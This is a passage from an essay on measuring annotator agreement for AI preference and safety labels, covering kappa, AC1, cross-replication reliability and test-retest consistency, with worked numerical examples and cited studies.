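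Shuffling balances only the two sides. It doesn't change how often annotators declare a tie, call a response unsafe or use the ends of a scale. With 80% agreement and evenly split wins, kappa is 0.60 without ties but 0.41 if ties make up 80% of the labels.

### Ties, scales and distances

An analyst can defensibly calculate agreement in several ways, even for the same items and answers. For example, two annotators might compare 100 pairs on a five-point scale from "first much better" to "second much better", with "about the same" in the middle. They give identical answers on 52 pairs, including eight ties. On 28 pairs they choose the same side but differ on the strength of the preference. On 12 pairs one chooses a tie and the other a slight preference. On the remaining eight they choose opposite sides, six times with slight preferences and twice with strong ones. Each annotator uses the five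 options on 20, 23, 14, 23 and 20 pairs, respectively.

| Treatment of the answers | Observed agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate options | 52% | 0.40 |
| Five points, disagreement measured in steps | – | 0.63 |
| No tie on the form, undecided annotators toss a coin | 82% | 0.64 |
| Three options: first, tie, second | 80% | 0.67 |
| Five points, disagreement measured in squared steps | – | 0.77 |
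| Winner only, dropping the 20 pairs with any tie | 90% | 0.80 |

The same two people's agreement is therefore "fair" by one calculation and reaches Krippendorff's 0.8 by another. Squared steps give a higher figure than plain steps because most of the disagreements are small, and squaring reduces their weight relative to large ones. The number of points on the scale also affects the coefficient. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that kappa with squared weights tends to rise as categories are added, so a finer scale can raise the coefficient without making anyone more consistent.

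The analyst must also choose the unit of judgement. In *PairPref*, annotators marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed on 87.72% of individual replies, with a kappa of 0.728, but chose exactly the same set in only 62% of situations. The two percentages are compatible, since four independent judgements with 87.72% agreement would all match about 59% of the time.

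Measured agreement also varies with the choice of coefficient. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a 2018 comparison by ten Hove and colleagues in which 20 agreement indices gave significantly different results on the same datasets.

A sensible rule is to measure agreement on the labels that will train the reward model. A developer who discards ties and ignores preference strength can justify using the last row of the table, provided they also report how many pairs they dropped. A developer who trains on preference strength needs a distance that accounts for it. The rule determines which coefficient each developer should report, but it also makes the 0.667 cutoff a different test for each.

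### Training annotators to agree

Many projects raise agreement before the main work begins by running a calibration round. Annotators label a trial batch and then either receive new instructions, as in Yasunaga and colleagues' pilots, or discuss their disagreements, as they did for *Reward Lightning*.

Some of these changes clearly improve the measurement. Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors. The caption "this is a photo of a person" may contain no errors, but it leaves out nearly everything. Without the new rule, one annotator could accept it and another reject it while both followed their instructions, because the developer knew which answer it wanted but hadn't told them. Telling annotators to ignore details that nobody could settle also removes noise.

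Rules about taste, by contrast, can raise kappa while making the labels slightly worse at predicting what users like. In the earlier dataset with 20% clear pairs and a kappa of 0.19, the team might add a rule that annotators must choose the shorter response in close pairs. If everyone obeys, agreement on those pairs is perfect and kappa for the dataset rises to 0.96. But if users have the same tastes as the annotators had before the rule, and favour the shorter response on half of the close pairs, a label based on an annotator's own taste would match a random user's choice on a close pair 52% of the time. A label based on the rule would match it 50% of the time.

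Tight deadlines can have a similar effect. James notes that they push people towards superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons.

The increase in kappa alone isn't enough to tell whether the question became clearer or the annotators developed a shared habit. It can help to check whether new annotators, given only the written instructions, agree as well as the original team did. Another check is to ask people who have never seen the instructions to judge a sample of the pairs. If the revised labels predict their choices better than the old labels did, the revision improved the measurement of preference. For labels about factual correctness, a trusted answer can replace these people's choices. The *Reward Lightning* procedure is especially doubtful because the team stopped when agreement stabilized, which would happen whether the annotators had converged on viewers'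 preferences or only on one another's.

*PairPref* shows that people can agree almost perfectly on answers that contradict a dataset's own labels. Before the human check, Lu and colleagues revised situations in 107 of the 200 sampled pairs. On 16 of the revised pairs, both annotators said that the preference applied in the situation originally labeled as one where it did not, and that it did not apply in the other. They supported the original labels on all 93 unchanged pairs. Their kappa of 0.985 is therefore excellent evidence that they understood the question alike, but it does not measure the accuracy of the labels.

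### How far better statistics repair the problem

Statisticians have proposed several remedies that keep the coefficient and improve how researchers report or interpret it. The simplest is a confidence interval. Bland gives an approximate standard error for n items:

standard error = √(A(1 − A)/n) / (1 − E)

For the 400 judgements of whether requests were answerable, kappa is −0.010 with a standard error of 0.33, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.66 to 0.64. The approximation is crude when so few labels differ, but the interval is wide enough to show that this kappa, based on nine rejections, is almost uninformative.

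The statistician Kilem Gwet accounts for this uncertainty when assigning verbal labels. In *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, he objects that every published scale labels a kappa of 0.5 "moderate", although it is not statistically significant with two raters, two categories and ten items. His method calculates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each band, adds these probabilities from the top band downwards, and selects the first band at which the total exceeds 95%. The *Reward Lightning* figure of 0.68 ± 0.03 keeps its label of "substantial", since the true value is almost certainly above 0.6. If the same 0.68 had come from 50 pairs instead of 1,000, the margin would be about ±0.13, the probability that the true value exceeds 0.6 would be about 88%, and the label would drop to "moderate".

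This improves on comparing a bare number with a cutoff, but it accounts only for sampling error. With 10,000 pairs in each dataset, the item-mix example would give kappas of 0.66 and 0.19 with margins of error of at most 0.02, and the method would confirm "substantial" agreement in one and "slight" in the other, even though the annotators behave identically. The usual intervals also leave out some of the sampling error. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) derives variances for a fixed set of raters and leaves the sampling of raters to other work. Such an interval shows how much kappa would vary if the same people labelled different items, but it omits the variation that comes from the choice of raters.

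The 2008 paper also introduces AC1, a coefficient designed for rare labels. Gwet argues that agreement by chance can occur only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters who put almost everything in one category are probably not guessing much. If π is the pooled share of one answer, he estimates the probability of guessing as 4π(1 − π) and assumes that a guess produces a match half the time. For a two-way choice this gives

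E = 2π(1 − π)

AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The *PairPref* judgements with a kappa of −0.010 have an AC1 of 0.98. In Gwet's simulations, with 95% of items in one category and each rater guessing 5% of the time, kappa was about a third below the true value and AC1 was within 1% of it. Both the simulations and the AC1 formula assume that raters either know the answer or guess between the two categories with equal probability.

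AC1 has a different weakness, which is that it can give careless annotators high scores. In an example from Bland, observer A answers "no" on 80 of 100 items and observer C answers "no" every time. They agree on 80% of items, with a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.76. Observer B, whose answers do follow A's to some extent, gets an AC1 of only 0.71 with A. Observer D, who also says "no" 80% of the time but whose answers are unrelated to A's, gets 0.53. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this happens because expected agreement in AC1 can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify at random, so a safety annotator who clicks "safe" on everything would look reliable.

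It makes sense to report both AC1 and kappa, because a high AC1 next to a low kappa is a sign that the labels are lopsided. Replacing kappa with AC1 would hide the false alarms in the safety example, where AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89 as unsafe responses become rarer. A team also can't apply the familiar kappa cutoffs to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for AC1. For shuffled two-way preferences, AC1 and kappa are the same, because both equal 2A − 1 when the two answers are equally common.

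Reporting agreement separately for easy and hard items comes closest to fixing the item-mix problem. In the example, both datasets would show 0.81 on clear pairs and 0.04 on close ones, and a reader would see that the annotators were equally good. But the team must sort the pairs without using the labels under test. If it calls a pair clear whenever its two annotators agreed, the clear pairs will have perfect agreement even if both annotators tossed coins. It could sort by the source of the responses, with pairs from a single model in one group and pairs that compare a strong model with a weak one in another, though this is only a rough guide to difficulty. More directly, it could ask other people to label the same pairs and sort by their answers.

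## Comparing agreement with a replication by other annotators

If other people label the same pairs, their labels can also provide a baseline to use instead of a fixed cutoff. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) proposes comparing a dataset's kappa with a replication instead of with a number such as 0.6 or 0.8. It gives three reasons why fixed cutoffs no longer suit much of the data AI developers collect. Crowdworkers, who differ in culture and training, now do much of the labelling that small teams of trained specialists used to do. Researchers increasingly ask annotators about subjective matters, such as the emotion on a face. And in many datasets one answer is far more common than the others, which lowers kappa.

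Imbalance matters little for shuffled two-way preferences, but the other two reasons apply in full. A defender of cutoffs can object to the one about crowdworkers, because a cutoff should expose poor training. A replication in which well-trained annotators label the same items helps resolve this. If they also have a kappa of 0.3, training the crowdworkers better probably won't help much. If they reach 0.7, the crowdworkers' labels have a problem that clearer instructions might fix.

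Two groups can have similar kappas even if one group's answers differ from the other's, so Wong and colleagues also measure agreement between the groups.

### Cross-kappa

Cross-kappa has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha:

cross-kappa = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

The difference is that every comparison takes one label from replication X and one from replication Y. The observed disagreement, dₒ, is the share of these pairs that differ when both labels belong to the same item. The expected disagreement, dₑ, is the share that differ when the labels can come from any two items. With n items, R labels per item in X and S labels per item in Y,

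dₒ = (1 / nRS) Σᵢ Σᵣ Σₛ D(xᵣᵢ, yₛᵢ)

dₑ = (1 / n²RS) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵣ Σₛ D(xᵣᵢ, yₛⱼ)

where D is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. On a scale, D can be the squared distance between them. Wong and colleagues also give a version for data with missing labels. With one annotator in each replication, cross-kappa is the same as Cohen's kappa. For shuffled two-way preferences it is 2A − 1, where A is now the rate at which an annotator from one group matches an annotator from the other.

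Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) has a small example with four items and two people in each group. These labels give the same totals:

| Item | Group X | Group Y | Cross-group pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | yes, yes | yes, yes | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | yes, no | yes, no | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | no, no | yes, no | 2 of 4 |

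Four of the 16 pairs differ, so dₒ = 0.25. Group X said yes five times out of eight and group Y six times, so dₑ = (5/8 × 2/8) + (3/8 × 6/8) = 0.4375. Cross-kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.4375 = 0.43.

Vanbelle and Albert (2009), in *Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters*, credit Schouten with an earlier coefficient, from 1982, that also averages over cross-group pairs. Its drawback, they note, is that the groups can score 1 only if everyone within each group also agrees, so two groups with identical but divided opinions always score below 1.

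### Correcting for noise

The psychologist Charles Spearman dealt with a similar problem in 1904. Suppose a measurement X is a true score T plus random error, and a measurement Y is a true score U plus random error. The errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from the true score:

rel(X) = var(T) / var(X)

The errors add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which is simply the covariance of T and U. They do add to the variances in the denominator of the correlation, and this gives

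corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) × √(rel(X) × rel(Y))

Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.5 can't correlate above 0.5, even if they measure the same thing. Spearman recovered the correlation between the true scores by dividing the observed correlation by √(rel(X) × rel(Y)). Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation, because noise attenuates, or weakens, the correlation.

Wong and colleagues put cross-kappa in place of the observed correlation and each replication's own kappa in place of its reliability:

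normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa of X × kappa of Y)

Kappa is not a correlation, so the substitution needs a justification. Vanbelle and Albert's model supplies one for two-way labels. Let Pᵢ be the share of annotator pool X that would choose the first response on item i, and let Qᵢ be the share of pool Y. Across items, these shares have means π₁ and π₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ. The average rate of agreement between the pools is then

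A = π₁π₂ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) + 2ρσ₁σ₂

The first two terms are chance agreement. Within pool X, kappa is σ₁² / (π₁(1 − π₁)), and likewise for Y. If both pools choose the first response equally often overall, so that π₁ = π₂ = π, then

cross-kappa = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (2π(1 − π)) = ρ × √(kappa of X × kappa of Y)

Normalised cross-kappa is then exactly ρ, the correlation between the two pools' shares. Shuffled preference labels meet the condition almost automatically.

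This explains why a perfect replication scores 1 even when agreement is low. In the earlier example with 20% clear pairs, kappa was 0.19. If a second pool splits on every pair in the same proportions, an annotator matches someone from the other pool as often as someone from their own, so cross-kappa is also 0.19 and the ratio is 0.19/0.19 = 1. With 80% clear pairs, kappa and cross-kappa would both be 0.66 and the ratio would again be 1, so the mix of items no longer affects the result. The rarity of a label doesn't affect it either. In the safety example, where 1% of responses were unsafe and kappa was 0.14, an equally accurate second pool would also produce a ratio of 1, although most of the "unsafe" labels would still be false alarms.

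Two pools can have a ratio of 1 even if they split in different proportions. Suppose pool X divides 90 to 10 on every pair, and pool Y favours the same response by 60 to 40. Their kappas are 0.64 and 0.04, cross-kappa is 0.16, and the ratio is 0.16/√(0.64 × 0.04) = 1. A reward model that closely fitted X's labels would score the favoured response 2.2 points higher than the other, while one that closely fitted Y's would score it 0.4 points higher. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also report both kappas.

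Vanbelle and Albert define perfect agreement more strictly, as equal shares on every item. Their coefficient compares agreement between the groups to the highest agreement within either group, and it would be 0.25 for these two pools. They applied it to a test in which 39 medical students and 11 experts judged how new information affected a diagnosis in 34 deliberately unclear situations. Their coefficient was 0.72, and Schouten's was 0.35. Comparing each group's most common answer gave 0.60. Requiring at least half of each group to choose the same answer gave 0.82 but left 16 of the 34 situations without a result.

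Different base rates also lower normalised cross-kappa. If one pool calls half of all responses unsafe and another calls a fifth unsafe, the value can't exceed 0.80, even if the two pools' shares of unsafe labels are perfectly correlated across responses. A low value for safety labels may therefore mean only that one pool is stricter.

### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues tested the method on facial expressions, which annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged against 31 labels, such as sadness, contentment and awe. Each of the 127,078 responses covers all 31 labels, so the dataset contains 3,939,418 judgements. At most two annotators in each city judged any one item. The table shows three of the labels, each compared between two cities.

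| Label | Kappa, one city | Kappa, other city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Agreement on sadness falls below the 0.6 cutoff in both cities. But annotators agreed with people in the other city nearly as often as with people in their own, so annotators in both cities evidently had much the same expressions in mind. Most of the disagreement must come from within each city, either because the expressions were ambiguous or because individual annotators were inconsistent.

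Contentment has the highest single kappa in the table, 0.64, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial". Yet annotators in one city agreed with those in the other no more often than chance. Annotators shared an idea of contentment within each city, but not across the two. The coefficients don't show why. The word may not translate well, people in the two cultures may read faces differently, or the two teams may have received different training. A developer who collected labels in only one of these cities would have had no sign of the disagreement.

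This is the study's best evidence against relying on a cutoff, because it shows that agreement within a pool can be fairly high even when the labels don't carry over to another pool. It doesn't support the original complaint that cutoffs are too strict. A cutoff of 0.667 would have rejected the contentment labels in both cities, but because agreement within each city was too low, not because the labels didn't carry over.

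Awe is the case that supports the complaint. Its kappas of 0.12 are only "slight", and a team using any of the usual cutoffs would discard the labels. The normalised figure of 0.69 (0.08/0.12 gives a slightly lower value because of rounding) suggests that annotators in the two cities still tended to see awe in the same faces, though it falls well short of a perfect replication. If 0.69 is the correlation between the cities' shares, one city's shares account for a little under half of the variance in the other's. Teams using Wong and colleagues' method still have to decide how much agreement is enough, and a fixed minimum for normalised cross-kappa would need its own justification.

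The 0.69 also describes what would happen with a very large number of annotators per item, and this dataset has two per city. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, measured how quickly averaging reduces noise. For each of 353 pairs of words, they twice collected 13 ratings of how similar the meanings were. One rating from each replication gave an alpha of 0.574, and the averages of all 13 gave 0.940. A formula that Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 predicts this well. If one label has reliability r, the average of k labels has reliability

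kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is 0.946 for r = 0.574 and k = 13. For awe, with r = 0.12, the average would need 30 labels per item to reach 0.8. For the InstructGPT labels, with a kappa of about 0.46, it would need five. The formula covers averages, such as the share of annotators who chose the first response. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, and they leave open whether the Landis and Koch bands should apply to averaged labels at all.

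### Checking a dataset that nobody has replicated

Few developers can afford to label everything twice, so Wong and colleagues suggest asking trusted annotators to relabel a random subset of the items. The developer compares the trusted annotators' kappa with the original annotators' kappa on the same items, then computes cross-kappa between the two groups. The subset has to be random because a sample of easy items would raise all three coefficients.

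Three invented results show how the figures work together:

| Original kappa | Trusted kappa | Cross-kappa | Normalised | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.97 | The items are hard or contested for everyone |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.95 | The original annotators make the same judgement with more noise |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.25 | The two groups are judging different things |

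A fixed cutoff of 0.6 would reject the original labels in the first two cases and accept them in the third. In the second case, the developer could train the annotators better or buy more labels. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of seven original labels would be as reliable as one trusted label. More labels wouldn't help in the third case, because averaging removes only the noise, and the two groups would still disagree.

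Data scientists at Google used a similar comparison to test new tools for labelling advertisements that break company policy. One group of generalists used the old tools, another used the new ones, and a group of experts provided the reference labels. The generalists with the old tools had the highest kappa of the three groups, but they flagged too many advertisements. Those with the new tools agreed less with one another and more with the experts, so a team choosing by kappa alone would have kept the worse tools. The new tools' advantage in agreement with the experts was small before normalisation and much larger after it, because the new tools had also made individual labels noisier.

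Unofficial Google Data Science treats agreement with experts as a measure of validity. That is reasonable when annotators apply a written policy that the experts know best. It is less clear whose labels to trust when annotators choose which of two answers they prefer, and experts and crowdworkers may apply different standards (a later section covers this). For a chat assistant meant for the public, a fresh sample of users may be a better reference than the developer's staff.

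Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, extend the idea to changes over time. They recommend repeating the collection at intervals, under similar or deliberately different conditions, and computing agreement within and across the repetitions. They applied this to nine existing datasets, including tweets, product reviews, news broadcasts and recordings of facial expressions. They also warn that a low alpha could come from a subjective task, poor guidelines or unsuitable annotators. Changing only one of these per repetition could show which is responsible.

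### Technical limits

Wong and colleagues left open how to calculate a confidence interval for cross-kappa or its normalised form, but other researchers have used general resampling methods. Unofficial Google Data Science prefers the bootstrap, which draws items at random from the data, with repeats, and recalculates the coefficient many times. Vanbelle and Albert used the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time, and obtained a standard error of 0.049 for their estimate of 0.72. Like the usual intervals for kappa, these intervals omit variation from the choice of annotators, so a study with two annotators in each group can have thousands of items and still provide little evidence about other annotators.

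The normalised figure is also unstable when either kappa is near zero. In the facial-expression data it reached 2.15 and 2.31 for shame and 1.41 for pride. No correlation can exceed 1, so these values can only come from dividing one small, uncertain number by another. The kappas for awe are also too close to zero to give a reliable ratio. If each of its three coefficients were uncertain by 0.03, the ratio could lie anywhere from 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 to 0.11/0.09 = 1.22. The normalisation is least precise for the labels with the lowest agreement, which could benefit most from it.

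The ratio has no meaning if a group's kappa is zero or negative. In the four-item example, group Y split on two items. Its kappa, with pooled shares, is 1 − 0.5/0.375 = −0.33, so the cross-kappa of 0.43 can't be normalised.

Finally, each replication needs at least two labels on the same items. Cross-kappa needs only one label from each group, but a group's own kappa requires pairs of labels from that group. Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so their developers would need to collect a second label from the original pool on the sampled items, as well as two labels from the trusted annotators.

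### Safety labels and preference labels

Later researchers have used cross-replication reliability mainly to compare demographic groups on safety labels. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 104 Americans had each labeled safe, unsafe or unsure. No demographic group had an alpha above 0.24, so all of them fall below the usual cutoffs. Men had an alpha of 0.187 and women 0.160, and the agreement between them was 0.175. But Wong and colleagues' formula gives 0.175/√(0.187 × 0.160) = 1.01, which means that men and women, taken as whole groups, replicated each other's labels almost exactly.

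Narrower demographic groups differed more. Prabhakaran and colleagues divided each group's alpha by its agreement with everyone outside the group. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group shares a perspective. The ratio was 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women. To test whether such ratios could arise by chance, they shuffled the demographic details among the annotators many times and recalculated. The result for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, although the group had only nine members.

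Their ratio is harder to interpret than normalised cross-kappa because it uses only one group's internal agreement. When the base rates are equal, it equals √(kappa of the group / kappa of the others) / ρ. A group that is less consistent than everyone else will therefore score below 1 even if its average opinion is identical to theirs. In the example of the two pools that split 90 to 10 and 60 to 40, the ratio is 4 for one and 0.25 for the other, while normalised cross-kappa is 1 for both. The 0.54 for Asian women is therefore weak evidence about whether their average view differs from other people's.

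Labels for AI-generated images show the same pattern. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), alpha was 0.238 among men and 0.253 among women, and agreement between the two groups was 0.243, which gives a normalised value of 0.99. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a within-to-between ratio of only 1.03 for Generation Z annotators as a whole but 1.38 for Black Generation Z annotators. A replication can therefore look nearly perfect between two broad groups even when smaller groups within them judge the images differently.

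Developers of automated graders often use a simpler baseline, the rate at which human raters agree with one another. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, reports that its grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of pass-or-fail verdicts, while human raters agreed with one another on 99.8%. The paper treats the human figure as a ceiling, and the grader reached 96.4% of it. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. If 90% of the verdicts were passes, the corrected values would be 0.79 and 0.99, and the grader would reach only 80% of the human figure.

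A grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement isn't a true ceiling either. If people split 84 to 16 on every pair of responses, two of them match 73% of the time, but a grader that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random person 84% of the time. Dividing the grader's rate by human agreement alone would give a score of 115%. Wong and colleagues' normalisation avoids this by also using the grader's own consistency. The human kappa is 0.46, the grader's is 1 and the cross-kappa is 0.68, so the result is 0.68/√(0.46 × 1) = 1.

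Nobody appears to have published normalised cross-kappas for preference labels. The facial-expression annotators recorded which emotions they saw rather than which of two responses they preferred, so the differences between cities may not be the same size for preferences. The same formulas apply, though. Anthropic's 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers converts to a cross-kappa of 0.26, but its meaning depends on how well each group agreed internally. If both groups had a kappa of 0.46, like the InstructGPT labellers, the normalised value would be 0.57, and the researchers and crowdworkers would have differed substantially in what they preferred. If both had a kappa of 0.30, the normalised value would be 0.87, and most of the disagreement would have been noise or differences of taste within each group. Two labels from each group on each of 500 comparisons would have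 been enough to estimate each kappa to within about 0.08 and tell these two possibilities apart.

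## Asking the same person twice

A replication can show that two groups split in the same way, but not how much of the disagreement within each group comes from stable differences of taste. Asking the same people again can measure that share if the analyst also knows how often different people agree.

### What a retest adds

Take one pair of responses, A and B. Suppose that person i picks A with probability pᵢ every time they see the pair, and that their answers on different occasions are independent. Two answers from this person match if both are A or both are B, which happens with probability

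pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)² = 1 − 2pᵢ + 2pᵢ²

Let m be the average of pᵢ across the annotator pool. Averaging the expression over everyone gives

agreement with oneself = 1 − 2m + 2 × mean(pᵢ²)

Two different people drawn at random each pick A with probability m, so

agreement with others = m² + (1 − m)² = 1 − 2m + 2m²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × (mean(pᵢ²) − m²) = 2 × variance of pᵢ

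The difference is zero if everyone has the same pᵢ, and it grows as pᵢ varies more across people. For a whole dataset, the analyst averages both rates over all pairs. With three or more options, the difference equals the sum of the variances of each option's probability across people.

Two hypothetical pools of annotators show why asking the same person twice matters. In one, everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 15% of the time. In the other, 85% of people always pick A and 15% always pick B.

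| | Everyone slips 15% of the time | A stable 15% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of pᵢ | 0 | 0.1275 |
| Agreement with others | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Agreement with oneself | 74.5% | 100% |

Both pools have a kappa of 0.49, so both fail a cutoff of 0.667. A replication doesn't distinguish them either, because a second sample from either pool would give a cross-kappa of 0.49 and a normalised value of 1. But they need different remedies. If each person judged the pair three times and the developer kept their most common answer, kappa would rise to 0.77 in the pool where people make occasional mistakes, but stay at 0.49 in the pool where a minority has a different preference.

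The formula also limits what better guidelines can achieve. A variance can't be negative, so different people can't agree with each other more often than they repeat their own answers. On shuffled two-way choices, a kappa of 0.667 requires 83.3% agreement. Annotators who repeat their own answers less often than that will miss the cutoff even if their tastes are identical.

Statistical models can partly identify stable differences between annotators without a retest. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits label disagreement into item difficulty, annotators' lasting tendencies, and interactions. In its case study, disagreement came mainly from stable tendencies and consistent alignments between annotators, not from ambiguous items alone. This kind of model can detect a general habit, such as favoring long answers, because the habit recurs across many items. But with only one label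 per person on each item, no model can distinguish with certainty between a preference specific to that item and a mistake.

### How often people repeat their answers

The most direct evidence about AI responses comes from a three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people favoured the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. A simple 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 57% to 79%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from so few people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it is a weak basis for the researchers' decision to drop the slight ones.

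The chance rate for the 58.6% figure is also below 50%, because participants could declare a tie the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat. If they used ties as often as in the main dataset, random answers would have matched the first choice only 41% of the time. The study can't show how much people's tastes differ, because each participant judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries and nobody else labelled the same pairs.

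Studies of other labelling tasks do allow the comparison. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked 22 people bilingual in German and English whether 96 texts were hateful, and asked them again two to eight weeks later. The annotators matched their own earlier labels 74.5% of the time and one another's 64.2% of the time. Disagreement between people was therefore 35.8 points, of which 25.5 would remain if everyone had the same leanings. The other 10 or so points reflect stable differences between annotators.

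These stable differences between people are not trivial. Cohen's kappa was 0.49 between one person's two rounds and 0.29 between different people. If we treat each person's two rounds as replicates, Spearman's correction gives a correlation of about 0.29/0.49 = 0.59 between two people's underlying leanings. The correlation would be 1 if people disagreed only because of random slips.

The majority label was more consistent than individual labels, matching across rounds on 88.4% of texts. A developer who needs only the majority view can therefore tolerate inconsistency in individual labels that would be a serious problem for a model of one user's tastes.

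Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (*Consistency is Key*, 2023) repeated the exercise on four tasks with 16 American crowdworkers and a two-week gap. They chose 50 texts per task on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so their figures are probably lower than a random sample would give. The last column below, which is not from their paper, is the difference between the two agreement rates divided by the total disagreement between people.

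| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Disagreement due to stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not (22 people) | 74.5% | 64.2% | 29% |
| Offensive or not (16 people) | 74.4% | 68.3% | 19% |
| Positive, negative or objective | 69.2% | 63.6% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% | 34% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 18% |

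The researchers expected stable differences to matter more for offensiveness and sentiment than for the two linguistic tasks. But stable differences had the largest share in judging whether one sentence follows from another, which people usually regard as an objective question. With so few annotators, gaps of several points between tasks may be due to chance.

They also proposed using the two rates to diagnose individual items. An item is subjective if people are consistent with themselves but not with one another, and ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled if they are consistent with neither themselves nor one another. To test this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two researchers agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and their final verdicts did not predict the agreement rates. The diagnosis may fail partly because 16 people provide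 so little information about a single item that a self-agreement rate of 74% would have a margin of error of about 21 points. Averages over a whole dataset are much more precise.

### Stable disagreement about kidneys

Moral choices show more clearly that people can disagree with one another but keep to their own views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the main study, 52 people saw six of the comparisons up to 20 times over two weeks. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, while the second would gain 10 but had an elderly dependant and had waited two years longer. People chose the first patient 47.1% of the time and the second 52.9%, so two random people would agree about half the time, as they would by chance.

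Yet each person made their own usual choice 86.4% of the time on average. This is higher than their retest agreement, because someone who departs from their usual choice on 20% of occasions will match themselves on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs of occasions. Given the reported spread between participants, 86.4% corresponds to a retest agreement of about 80%. Stable differences between people then account for about 60% of the disagreement on this comparison, and about 55% on the other two controversial ones. A low kappa here would mostly reflect differences in what people believe about fairness, which revising the instructions would not remove.

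The inconsistency that remained does not seem to come from carelessness. On this comparison, participants spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that differed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. A pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this, since equal scores give a probability of 0.5. On the three easy comparisons, people repeated their usual choice at least 99% of the time.

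A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025), supports these results. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but did not provide three valid sessions. Those who kept returning may be more conscientious than most, so a typical annotator may be less consistent than these figures suggest.

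Consistency also depends on the question. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the repetitions was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had written the labelling scheme.

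### Memory, fatigue and changed minds

The derivation assumes that people answer independently each time and that their leanings stay the same. If they remember their earlier answer and repeat it, self-agreement is too high. Suppose this happens on 40% of items in the pool where everyone slips. Self-agreement rises from 74.5% to 0.4 + 0.6 × 74.5% = 84.7%, and the analyst would attribute 40% of the disagreement to stable differences that don't exist.

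A gap between the rounds reduces this problem, but researchers often leave none. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. Fifteen of these did not give enough information to determine the delay, and most of the others repeated items in the same session.

The hate-speech study suggests that two weeks may be long enough to keep memory from inflating self-agreement. Annotators saw half of the texts again in the other language, so they could not recognise the wording. They matched their earlier labels on 76.9% of these texts and on 72.3% of the unchanged ones. If they had relied on remembering the wording, they would have matched more often on the unchanged texts. Annotators are more likely to remember their answers after the three-day gap in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*,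 so its 68% self-agreement may be too high.

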